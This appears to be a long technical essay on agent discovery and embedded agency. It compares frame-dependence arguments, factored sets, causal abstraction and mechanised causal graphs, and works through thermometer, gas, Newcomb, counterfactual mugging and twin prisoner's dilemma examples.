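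Some people in online forum discussions go further and treat agency as a fact about models only. They argue that nothing in the world separates an agent from its surroundings, and that we draw the boundary ourselves when we describe what we see. One objection is that the same reasoning would abolish every difference between things. The thermometer example supports this objection. Where the label "decision" goes depends on the graph, but all three modellers could agree that the workshop would build different thermometers if people changed scales, which is a fact about the world.

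*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a more careful version of the claim. It starts from a definition of agency with four conditions, due largely to Barandiaran and co-authors (2009), and argues that deciding whether a system meets any one of them requires an arbitrary choice.

- **An agent has a boundary.** A person who uses a stick may or may not include the stick. For a learning program with a neural network, we can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the program's optimal policy may differ as a result.
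- **An agent is the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the answer depends on the choice of variables.
- **An agent has goals.** We could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having the goal of setting it to 20°C. We need some further principle to exclude goals like this as meaningless.
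- **An agent adapts.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive if any change of output counts. It looks fixed if we notice that it always gives the same output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four, also depends on the frame. This follows if we can make the four choices separately, because changing one is then enough to change whether a system counts as an agent. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

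In their condition about the source of actions, Abel and colleagues claim more than the thermometer example shows. They say that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another refutes its presence, but all three thermometer graphs contain exactly one agent and differ in what it decides and wants. In the forum discussion of "Discovering Agents", one of its co-authors expected the presence of agency to survive a coarser choice of variables, even though the number of agents and the labels may not, but had no results to support this. The paper itself warns that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm discovers agents at all. Some omissions do remove agency, since a graph with only the blueprint has no decisions or utilities.

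The condition about goals is weaker once experiments are possible. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour alone cannot determine a system's reward, because a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* acknowledges a similar problem with its own definition, under which every variable is an agent with respect to a constant utility. It therefore defines a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The broken thermostat fails this test. The modeller still has to choose the variables, but an experiment can then determine whether one of them is a non-trivial agent, which observation alone cannot do.

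"Arbitrary" is also a stronger word than "relative". An object's speed depends on the reference frame, but physicists can convert speeds between frames and can't choose whatever answer they like. The proof about the actor-critic system provides a similar conversion between two graphs. A modeller can also be wrong. For example, the diagram with the actor as a chance variable treats the actor's rule as fixed, but the rule changes.

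*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. In its account, whether something is an agent depends on what the observer counts as an object, what counts as outside it, and how far ahead one looks. The paper argues that this doesn't make agency an arbitrary observer effect, because these choices are part of specifying the system. It compares systems only when the choices match.

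*A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects the starting point and instead grounds agency in a system's own organisation, including the way its processes sustain one another. It treats probabilistic graphs as redescriptions of that organisation. On this view, a thermometer would presumably never be an agent, whatever variables a modeller left out, because it does nothing to sustain itself. This definition avoids frame-dependence, but an investigator would still need variables to find out whether a system is organised in the right way.

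### Choosing a factorisation

Garrabrant's framework removes the need to list variables, since every partition of the worlds is a variable. The four rows of the designer's table can serve as four worlds, with the scale in use and the workshop's convention as factors. The blueprint's history contains both factors, while the thermometer's contains only the scale, because the designer compensates for the convention. Ignoring the blueprint doesn't change these histories, so it cannot change what the thermometer depends on, although it seemed to in the mechanised graphs.

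This stability has drawbacks. The factored set doesn't mark the blueprint as a decision or correctness as a goal, and correctness doesn't vary, since the designer always gets the blueprint right. The thermometer also comes strictly before the blueprint in structural time, although the workshop builds the thermometer afterwards. A similar cancellation occurred in the mouse example when the slip noise had only two values.

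Somebody must also choose or infer the factors. The convention and the blueprint would also form a factorisation of the same four worlds, but the scale in use would then depend on both, as though people adopted whatever scale suited the workshop. If the scale and the convention were each equally likely to take either value, the probabilities would fit this factorisation as well as the sensible one. Other probabilities can rule it out, but the trivial factorisation fits any probabilities.

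Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the theory for his *Alignment Newsletter*, illustrates the choice of factorisation with six items: chai, Caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, Sprite and strawberry sorbet. They can be factored by type (drink, dessert or savoury) and temperature (hot or cold), or by first letter (C, L or S) and number of words (one or two). First letter and temperature do not form a factorisation, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and both begin with L. Shah leaves open which factorisation to use, but suggests that someone who wants to know what needs a glass might prefer type and temperature. The choice then depends on the modeller's interests, much as it does in a causal graph.

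The same question arises for agents. Shah describes agency as a way of dividing the world into an "agent" feature and an "environment" feature that together determine what happens. Choosing these features means drawing the boundary that Abel and colleagues say is up to the observer. Shah adds that most of the work of applying factored sets to embedded agents is still to be done.

Garrabrant avoids the choice by accepting a conclusion about time only if it holds in every factored set that fits the data, though few conclusions may meet that condition. These conclusions still depend on which worlds the observer can tell apart. For example, if she never notices which scale a thermometer has, she can't ask what the scale depends on.

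## A gas and its temperature

The three modellers of the thermometer each used a single set of variables, but some questions involve two levels of description. To ask whether a gas affects a thermometer only through its temperature, we need the particles' energies and the temperature in the same model, even though the temperature is a function of the energies. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an image, where an object's position is a function of the pixels.

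A gas of two particles is enough to show the difficulty. Let X₁ and X₂ be the particles' energies, which are independent. Each is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The sum Y = X₁ + X₂ serves as the temperature. The thermometer reads Z = Y + N, where the error N is independent of both energies and is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.

| Energies (X₁, X₂) | Temperature Y | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
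|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

### Why no graph fits

In the table, the reading is independent of the energies given the temperature, because the two rows with temperature 1 are identical. It is also independent of the temperature given the energies, because the energies determine the temperature. With nothing given, the reading and the temperature are dependent, because a reading of 0 has probability 0.8 at temperature 0 and is impossible at the other two temperatures.

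No causal graph over X₁, X₂, Y and Z can be both Markov (every d-separation is an independence) and faithful (every independence is a d-separation). Two variables joined by an arrow can't be d-separated, so in a faithful graph no arrow joins variables that are independent given other variables. The reading is independent of each energy given the temperature, and of the temperature given the energies, so in a faithful graph it has no arrows. It is then d-separated from the temperature, which violates the Markov condition because the reading depends on the temperature.

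Most people would draw the graph X₁ → Y ← X₂ with a further arrow Y → Z. This graph is Markov but not faithful, because no d-separation in it corresponds to the second fact.

The gas violates the intersection axiom, under which A is independent of B and C together if it is independent of B given C and of C given B. The d-separations of any graph obey this axiom, including graphs with extra hidden variables, so adding hidden causes does not help. Probabilities obey it too if every combination of values can occur. In that case we could get from any combination of energies and temperature to any other by changing only the energies or only the temperature at each step. No step would change the chances for the reading, so they would be the same for every combination. In the gas, most of these steps lead to impossible combinations. The possible combinations fall into three separate groups, one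 for each temperature, and the chances can differ between groups.

A modeller could avoid this by giving Y a small error of its own, so that Y differs from the sum one time in a thousand and the reading still follows Y. The graph would then be faithful. However, Y would be an imperfect record of the temperature, and any statistical test for the arrow Y → Z would have to rely on the one case in a thousand where Y and the sum differ.

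*Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) describes methods going back to 1988 for removing from a graph variables that are exact functions of others. These methods don't help someone who wants to reason about the temperature, because they remove it. In 1990 Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to D-separation (with a capital D), which treats a variable as known once everything that determines it is known. If we mark Y as an exact function of its parents, D-separation recovers the second fact from the usual graph.

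According to Mayer, D-separation is adequate for functions in general position, which roughly means functions with no special properties. Addition has a special property, because subtracting one energy, X₁, from the sum, Y, gives the other, X₂. If we attach two noisy sensors to the second particle, they are independent given Y and X₁, because Y and X₁ determine X₂. D-separation misses this independence because it only accounts for parents determining their children, and X₂ is a parent of Y.

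### Setting the temperature while holding the particles fixed

Kenton and colleagues infer arrows from experiments, so they don't need the data to be faithful. Their leave-one-out procedure works for at least one kind of exact function. The mouse's decision rule is an exact function of the ice and cheese settings, but an experimenter can impose a different rule without changing the settings, at least in a simulation.

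She can't do this with a temperature. To test for the arrow Y → Z, she must hold both energies fixed and change only their sum. To test for X₁ → Z, she must change one energy while holding the other energy and the sum fixed. Neither is possible. If she skips these comparisons, she finds no arrow from the gas to the reading, even though heating the gas changes the reading.

The procedure gives an answer on paper, because a structural causal model lets us replace the equation Y = X₁ + X₂ with Y = 2 while both energies are 0. The model then predicts a reading of 2 or 3. Nobody could check this prediction, because no gas has energies that add up to both 0 and 2. Assumption 5 of the correctness theorem also fails. It requires that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way she likes, but she can't change how a sum depends on its terms. The cutting tests therefore can't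 determine whether somebody who heats the gas wants energetic particles for their own sake or only a higher temperature, since that would require disconnecting the temperature from the particles.

Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, which rules out such cases, since a temperature of 2 excludes an energy of 0. The modeller therefore has to choose between X₁ → Z ← X₂ and Y → Z. Either graph is Markov and faithful for its own variables, but neither can express the fact that the particles affect the reading only through their sum, because that fact involves both levels.

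### The same facts from histories

A factored space for the gas has three two-valued factors, X₁, X₂ and N, so it has eight worlds. The energies, the temperature and the reading are functions of these factors, and each has a history conditional on what is already known.

| What is known | History of the pair of energies | History of the temperature | History of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {X₁, X₂} | {X₁, X₂} | {X₁, X₂, N} |
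| temperature is 0 or is 2 | empty | empty | {N} |
| temperature is 1 | {X₁, X₂} | empty | {N} |
| both energies | empty | empty | {N} |

If the temperature is 1, either energy determines the other, but the history must still include both, because combining X₁ from the world with energies (1, 0) and X₂ from the one with (0, 1) would give (1, 1), whose temperature is 2. The error N can vary freely, so the history of the reading contains only N.

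All three facts follow. Given any temperature, the histories of the energies and the reading share no factors. Given the energies, the temperature's history is empty, so it overlaps with no other history. With nothing given, the histories of the temperature and the reading share two factors.

The intersection axiom fails for structural independence, as it should, because keeping it would mean denying one of the three facts. Its two premises concern histories under different knowledge. The temperature's history is empty when we know the energies, but it can still overlap with the reading's history when we don't.

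Composition, the rule that a variable independent of two others separately is also independent of the pair, does hold. Whatever we condition on, the history of a pair is the union of the two variables' histories, so a history that overlaps neither of them cannot overlap the pair's. The rule is useful for moving between levels. If the thermometer's error is structurally independent of each particle's energy, it is also structurally independent of the temperature and every other function of the two energies.

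Garrabrant and colleagues restate the fundamental theorem for random variables: structural independence is equivalent to statistical independence in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Soundness is the implication from structural to statistical independence, and completeness is the converse. The result includes the classical soundness and completeness theorem for d-separation, which covers only the variables in the graph, and extends it to any functions of the factors, including sums.

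For the strong version of the theorem, it is enough that the independence holds throughout some small region of these distributions. In the gas, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second particles have energy 1. The covariance of temperature and reading is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), which is zero only if neither energy ever varies. This happens only at the four corners of the square of possible values for a and b, so a researcher is unlikely to encounter this case by accident.

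The factored space represents being caused by something and being defined by it in the same way. In structural time the energies are strictly before the temperature, just as the temperature is strictly before the reading. But a gas doesn't acquire its energies first and its temperature later, so "before" means "more basic" in the first case and "earlier" in the second, even though the histories look alike. Leave-one-out discovery at least fails when a variable is a matter of definition, so the experimenter can tell that she has mixed two levels.

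### One graph for each level

Defenders of causal graphs can reply that the two levels don't need to share a graph. Causal abstraction uses a separate causal model for each level and a map between them. Paul Rubenstein and co-authors proposed it in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed it in 2019. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern's strictest version, as perhaps the paradigm case.

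For the gas, the fine model is X₁ → Z ← X₂, the coarse model is Y → Z, and the map adds up the energies. As with the actor and critic, the coarse model is a valid abstraction if interventions give matching results in both models. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) requires the whole distribution of results to match.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that one coarse intervention may correspond to several fine ones. Setting the temperature to 1 could mean setting the energies to (0, 1) or to (1, 0). In our gas, either setting gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The coarse model predicts the same probabilities, so the abstraction is valid.

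Now suppose the thermometer touches only the first particle, so that Z = 2X₁ + N. The average reading is 0.2 if we set the energies to (0, 1) and 2.2 if we set them to (1, 0). The coarse model predicts 1.2 in both cases. No other coarse model would do better at both, because "set the temperature to 1" no longer has a definite effect. Total cholesterol is a well-known real example. It is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind is raised.

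*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics* measures such disagreements with a consistency error, which can be the squared difference between the two models' results. For the average readings here, the error is 1 in each case. This matters because some authors call a map an abstraction without checking whether the models agree. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), an α-abstraction may use any map that reaches every coarse variable and value, even if the two models disagree, and their agreement is measured separately.

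Fine variables can also be grouped without adding them up. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) puts them into clusters and defines the effect of a cluster as the effect of setting all its members at once. This removes the ambiguity, since the experimenter has to specify both energies, but the temperature is no longer a variable she can set.

In this example, causal abstraction and factored spaces check the same thing. All energies with the same sum give the same distribution of readings (the first fact from the table), so the abstraction is valid. The same fact makes the temperature counterfactable relative to the reading, in Garrabrant's terms. We can ask what the thermometer would have shown at temperature 2 without saying how the gas got there, or at temperature 1 without saying which particle is energetic. With the lopsided thermometer, the abstraction is not valid and the temperature is not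 counterfactable relative to the reading.

The condition on histories can fail while the abstraction condition holds if the energies and the thermometer reading have a common cause. Suppose sunlight warms both the first particle and the thermometer. On days when the temperature is 1, finding that the first particle is the energetic one suggests sunshine and so a higher reading, which makes the energies and the reading dependent given the temperature. But if an experimenter sets the energies herself, they affect the reading only through their sum, and the abstraction remains valid. Histories describe what we can learn by observing, while the abstraction condition describes what happens when we intervene, so the abstraction condition is the relevant one for identifying agents by experiment.

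In the version of causal abstraction that *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics* uses, each fine variable belongs to at most one coarse variable. A coarse model of the gas therefore can't contain both the temperature and whether the two energies are equal, because each depends on both particles' energies. A factored space can contain both, along with every other function of the energies.

Neither approach helps when nobody can say what the map is. Beckers (2025) doubts in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that a stable map exists in many cases, because everyday causal concepts are often ambiguous and speakers have never decided how they relate to finer detail. The objection applies equally to factored spaces, because every variable has to be a definite function of the world. Temperature meets that condition, but it is less obvious that a person's mood does.

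### Merging the bandit's rounds

Kenton and colleagues derive the bandit's mechanised graph by marginalising (removing) the first round's choice and reward and merging the two rounds' mechanisms. This is a change of level, so it is evidence that mechanised graphs are compatible with such changes.

Merging the rounds avoids the difficulty with temperature because it involves no totals or averages. Each setting of a merged mechanism corresponds to exactly one setting in the detailed graph, with the same value in both rounds. The merged graph therefore cannot represent experiments that treat the rounds differently. For example, if one lever pays in round 1 and the other in round 2, the program may pull the wrong lever in round 2.

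The derivation also never puts a merged variable in the same graph as the variables it came from, so it keeps a separate graph for each level. Kenton and colleagues present the derivation as a single example and leave marginalisation in game graphs to future work. The later proof about the actor and critic comes closer to a general method, because it shows that two levels are consistent under interventions on mechanisms.

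### What factored spaces have been shown to handle

The 2024 theorem shows that, once we have the factors, we can derive the structural independences among variables at all levels together. No ordinary causal graph can do this for the gas. The claim that factored spaces handle coarse-graining is well supported in this sense, but it is weaker if it also covers interventions, the choice of coarse variables, or time.

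There seems to be no published theory of interventions on the coarse variables of a factored space. The chimera function changes factors, and the temperature isn't a factor. Mayer links histories to structural causal models, where interventions are well understood. He told a reader that "X causes Y" means that X comes before Y in the graph of every structural causal model that accounts for the independence without coincidence. But his proof assumes that every variable has its own noise, and the sum of the energies has none of its own.

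*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) belongs to a separate framework, causal spaces, which includes interventions from the start. An intervention imposes a new distribution on part of the space. For example, one could set the temperature to 1 by making the energies (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. The modeller has to supply the rules for what follows from each intervention. Garrabrant would want these rules derived from a product of factors, which the framework does not do.

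A factored space treats every partition as a variable, so temperature has no special status, but the gas suggests a way to pick it out. Of the fifteen partitions of the four combinations of energies, only two make the energies independent of the reading once we know which part contains the actual combination. These are the temperature and the complete list of energies. Temperature is the coarser of the two, so it is the coarsest summary of everything about the gas that affects the thermometer's reading. Garrabrant has suggested a similar criterion, which he calls vague and rough. The variable it selects depends on what one wants to predict. For the lopsided thermometer, it would select the energy of the first particle instead.

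It would also be hard to apply to a larger gas. A hundred such particles have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of energies, and their sum has 101 possible values. A causal model at the coarse level needs only those 101 values, but the factored space keeps every combination. One can still work out some histories by reasoning, but nobody could test all the partitions.

Structural time is least informative for variables that depend on everything. On a finite Game of Life grid, the number of live cells now and the number in the next generation both depend on every starting cell. They have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other in structural time, although one comes first in ordinary time. If fresh randomness enters at each step, the later count has more factors in its history, so the earlier count is strictly before it. In a deterministic world, an agent's overall plan and its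 overall result could have the same history for the same reason, so structural time would not show which came first.

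## An agent whose choice is predicted

The ice and the cheese in the mouse's world stay the same whatever rule the mouse follows. This may not hold for an embedded agent, because something in its world may contain a model of the agent and act on the model's predictions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour, but that others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. Philosophers have studied such cases for decades through thought experiments, and Garrabrant applies his framework to two of them.

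### Two decision problems

In transparent Newcomb, a woman stands in front of two see-through boxes. The small box contains $1,000, and the large one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the large box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the large box if and only if it predicted that she would take the large box alone on seeing it full. (In Newcomb's original problem, the large box is opaque.)

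If she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only the large one. But people who would take both rarely see the million. Suppose everyone takes both when the large box is empty. Then someone who would take only the large box on seeing the million expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while someone who would take both expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

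Vladimir Nesov posed the other problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfect predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again. Paying now costs $100 and gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

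In both problems, the best choice after seeing the box or the coin differs from the best policy beforehand.

### Observing an event

Garrabrant uses orthogonality to define when an agent observes an event E. One partition, A, represents the agent's choice, with its parts as the options. Another, W, records everything the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
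2. Given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

The agent can then safely assume that E happens, because its choice does not affect whether E happens and affects nothing it cares about if E does not happen.

We can make "safely" exact by writing out the expected utility of an option a:

P(E given a) × (expected utility given a and E) + P(not E given a) × (expected utility given a and not E)

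If A is orthogonal to E, neither probability depends on the option. If A is also orthogonal to W when E fails, the expected utility in the last term doesn't depend on the option either. The options then rank in the same order whether or not the agent takes E for granted. In Newcomb and the mugging the order changes, so at least one of these conditions must fail in each.

A model of transparent Newcomb with four worlds is enough to show which. Its two factors are what the woman would do if she saw the million and whether the predictor is right.

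| On seeing the million, she would | Predictor | Large box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | right | full | $1,000,000 |
| take one box | wrong | empty | $1,000 |
| take both | right | empty | $1,000 |
| take both | wrong | full | $1,001,000 |

This example has the same structure as the noisy line, with her choice as the bit sent and the contents of the box as the bit received. The history of the contents includes both factors, so her choice is not orthogonal to whether the box is full. The condition about W holds, because she wins $1,000 whenever the box is empty. Choosing different factors would not make the two variables orthogonal, because orthogonal variables are always independent, and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time makes the contents depend on her choice.

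For the mugging, the factors are the coin and what you would do on tails.

| On tails, you would | Coin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pay | tails | −$100 |
| pay | heads | +$10,000 |
| refuse | tails | 0 |
| refuse | heads | 0 |

Your choice is orthogonal to the coin, but the condition about W fails because, given heads, the result depends on what you would have done on tails.

The definition of observation specifies when an agent can ignore the possibilities that its senses seem to have ruled out, so the woman can look at a box without observing it in this sense.

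### Carrying an umbrella

A man looks out of the window and takes an umbrella if it is raining. This should count as observing the weather, but only if we describe his choice in the right way. Suppose first that he must decide before he looks, so that his choice is a single factor, "take it" or "leave it". Then he doesn't observe rain, because his choice also matters on dry days, when the umbrella is a nuisance.

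If he looks first, he can choose separately for each kind of weather. The three factors are now the weather, what he does if it rains and what he does if it is dry, which makes eight worlds. His choice as a whole is the pair of responses, and it is orthogonal to the weather. Given the day's weather, his response to the other kind has no effect on how his day goes.

Garrabrant builds this splitting into his definition of observing a partition. The whole choice must be orthogonal to the partition and must divide into one piece for each part. Each piece must be orthogonal to W whenever its part does not occur. He describes the pieces roughly as subagents that each observe a different part.

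Suppose instead that a neighbour invites the man to picnics on dry days, but only if she thinks he is the sort of person who carries an umbrella in the rain. His response to rain now affects what happens on dry days, as in the mugging, so he no longer observes the weather. Since people often judge one another in this way, the conditions for observation may seldom hold exactly. Garrabrant suggests that an agent might assume orthogonality as a simplification. For example, an agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails.

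*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents a related formalism. A Cartesian frame is in effect a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. A factored set with two factors is such a table without a label showing which factor is the agent. Garrabrant thinks that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, which Cartesian frames mostly do not.

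### The predictor in a mechanised graph

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with three object-level variables: the choice D, the prediction P (which determines what is in the large box), and the winnings U. Both D and P have arrows to U. The transparent version also has an arrow P → D, because the woman sees what is in the large box before she chooses.

Her choice does not affect the prediction, which the predictor has already made. The mechanism for her choice, D̃, is her decision rule, which specifies what she does on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. The mechanism for the prediction, P̃, is the probability that the predictor fills the large box. This probability depends on her rule: it is 0.99 if she would take one box on seeing the million, and 0.01 otherwise. The graph therefore has an arrow D̃ → P̃.

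Algorithm 1 would reject a graph with an arrow straight from the rule, D̃, to the prediction, P, even though the predictor reads the rule, because P would then have two mechanism parents, P̃ and D̃, instead of one. This restricts what P̃ can mean. Suppose an experimenter takes P̃ to be the predictor's method, "read the agent's rule and get it wrong one time in a hundred". If she holds the method fixed and changes the rule, the prediction changes, and the algorithm finds the forbidden arrow. She has to take P̃ to be the resulting probability instead.

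The predictor's accuracy is then part of the equation that links D̃ to P̃ rather than a variable, so the experimenter can't ask how the woman would respond to a worse predictor. To ask this, the experimenter would have to add an object-level variable for whether the predictor read the rule correctly, with the success rate as its mechanism.

Predicting the act itself, rather than the rule, causes a worse problem. In the transparent version, D → P and P → D would form a loop between object-level variables, which a mechanised model forbids. MacDermott and colleagues show that the problem does not come from the graph. Suppose the woman decides to take one box if and only if the large box is empty. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it fills the large box and she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the large box empty and she takes one, so no predictor can be right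 about her act. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend making predictions depend on the rule. What she would do on seeing a full box is a fact about her rule, and the predictor can be right about it whatever the rule is. The factored set above also makes the prediction depend on the rule.

The mechanised graph also distinguishes two cases that Garrabrant's definition treats alike. Suppose the predictor only tests the woman's blood for a gene that inclines people to take one box. Her choice and the contents of the box are still entangled through the gene, so she still does not observe the contents. But if an experimenter changed only her rule, the contents would stay the same, and the experimenter would find no arrow D̃ → P̃. The definition of observation has the same difficulty as the entanglement test had with the stiff mouse in the cold.

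### Six decision theories on one graph

Separating the rule from the act lets MacDermott and colleagues express rival decision theories as different calculations on similar graphs. Evidential decision theory treats the act D as evidence and calculates the expected winnings given D and what the agent has seen. Causal decision theory also takes into account what the agent has seen, but intervenes on D. Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule D̃ and ignores what the agent has seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), where the agent considers what would follow if its decision function had a different output, rather than if its body moved differently.

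In the original Newcomb problem, the woman's choice to take one box is evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction, so evidential decision theory recommends one box. An intervention on D cuts the link between the act and the rule, so the act carries no information about the prediction, and causal decision theory recommends both boxes. When the boxes are transparent, she already knows the prediction, so her act is no further evidence about it, and both theories recommend both boxes. An intervention on D̃ changes P̃ as well as D, so functional decision theory recommends one box in both versions.

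MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates rules without conditioning on what the agent has seen, and updateful if it evaluates acts given what the agent has seen. Combining this distinction with the evidential, causal and functional approaches gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
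| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateful and updateless theories give different answers in transparent Newcomb and in counterfactual mugging. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay, while one following updateless decision theory pays. Evidential decision theory and its updateless version agree, however, when the agent observes an event in Garrabrant's sense, because the expected-utility calculation above then gives the same ranking with or without updating.

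In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An intervention on one agent's rule could change how the code runs in that agent only, leaving the twin's rule unchanged, or it could change how the code runs everywhere, including in the twin. Functional decision theory requires knowing the effects of the second kind of intervention. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn these effects from observation and experiment. This is a problem for a framework whose main attraction is that its arrows correspond to experiments. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as an adequate substitute for most purposes, since it requires only observed frequencies.

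### An agent that the algorithm misses

People who get rich in transparent Newcomb leave $1,000 behind when they see the million, which violates the correctness theorem's assumption of optimal choice. The algorithm should still find the woman, because her choice directly affects her winnings. But it tests her rule while holding P̃ fixed. If she knows that the prediction no longer depends on her rule, she has no reason to leave the small box, so the tests would not show how she behaves when the prediction does depend on it.

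An agent goes undetected if its act has no direct effect on its own utility. This happens in one of the two cases Kenton and colleagues give where Assumption 1 is violated. For example, Ann either leaves her garden gate open or locks it. Each day Ben walks either through her garden or along the road. The garden is quicker unless the gate is locked and he has to turn back. Ann enjoys the company whenever Ben comes into the garden. Ben has to pick his route before he can see the gate, but he knows her habits.

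| Gate | Ben's route | Ben's utility | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | garden | 2 | 1 |
| open | road | 1 | 0 |
| locked | garden | 0 | 1 |
| locked | road | 1 | 0 |

On any given day, the gate (A) makes no difference to Ann, because her utility depends only on Ben's route (B) and he has already chosen it. The object-level graph therefore has no path from A to her utility. Her habit (Ã) does matter, because if she always leaves the gate open, Ben learns to come through the garden. The influence runs from Ã to the way Ben chooses his route (B̃), then to B, and then to Ann's utility.

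Algorithm 1 correctly draws the arrow Ã → B̃, since Ben's rule responds to Ann's. To test whether Ann's rule responds to anything, the experimenter holds Ben's rule fixed. Both of Ann's rules are then equally good for her, and by assumption she breaks ties in a fixed order, so her rule never changes and Algorithm 1 draws no arrow into Ã. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the gate and Ann's utility as chance variables and identifies Ben as the only agent.

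This is a real failure, because Ann may well adapt. If she came to prefer solitude, she might start locking the gate so that Ben would stay away. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit the influence of their own rules. Dropping the assumptions that exclude such agents would presumably not be enough, because if Ann knows that the experimenter is holding Ben to one route, she has no reason to touch the gate, however cunning she is. To see her adapt, the experimenter would have to change her tastes and leave Ben free to respond.

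Counterfactual mugging comes close to this case. If Omega asked for a nod instead of $100, the nod would have no direct effect on anyone's money, and the algorithm would miss a person who nods for the sake of the $10,000.

A factored set would show Ann's adaptation. If her taste for company is a factor, it appears in the history of her habit. But her taste also appears in the history of Ben's route, because he responds to her habit. The histories do not show that the habit serves Ann's taste while the route serves Ben's convenience.

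### Effects that seem to come first

In *Saving Time* (2021), a MIRI essay that introduced factored sets, Garrabrant explains that he wanted to rescue the concept of time from the loops that decision problems create. In Newcomb's problem, the choice physically comes after the boxes are filled, but it is tempting to think of it as coming before. He proposes letting an abstract version of something come at a different time from the detailed version. An abstract model of the woman's action then comes before the boxes are filled, and the action itself comes later.

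The essay also explains why Pearl's graphs don't allow this. An abstract version is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to abstract, which puts the abstract version later. In a factored set, a coarser partition never comes after a finer one, because any factors that determine the finer partition also determine the coarser one.

The four worlds for transparent Newcomb support most of this. What the woman would do on seeing the million has a history of one factor, so it comes strictly before the contents of the box, whose history has two. What she actually takes depends on the same two factors as the contents, so it is tied with them in structural time. If we add a factor for slips of her hand, the act comes strictly after the contents. The loop then becomes a line from her disposition to the contents of the box to her act. The mechanised graph gives the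 same order, since its arrows run from D̃ to P̃ to P to D. Both frameworks resolve the loop in this problem in much the same way, by separating the rule from the act.

The two frameworks differ more over ordinary planning, which a mechanised graph represents with backward arrows from the mechanisms of later events to the decision rule. Garrabrant suggests instead, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, that the agent's model of the effects is a coarser version of the world after the decision. This works if that world still contains whatever the agent based its forecast on. The mouse's forecast depends on the ice and cheese settings, which are still there after it moves. But the mouse's final position and reward alone don't determine its forecast, and an agent's model may not match the effects at any level of detail if its beliefs are false. The mechanised account requires only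 that the agent would respond if the mechanisms of later events changed.

### Rules that depend on each other

*Saving Time* describes a causal loop that Garrabrant considers an important part of the structure rather than an illusion. Two programs that can read each other's code play a prisoner's dilemma. Each is a FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, and each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

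A small factored set can model two programs, each of which is either a FairBot or a program that always defects. The two factors are the first program's type and the second program's type. Each program cooperates exactly when both are FairBots, so whether the first cooperates and whether the second cooperates are the same partition. The loop between them therefore becomes a tie in structural time, where each comes before the other but neither comes strictly before. Garrabrant would put an abstract proof of cooperation before the detailed running of the programs.

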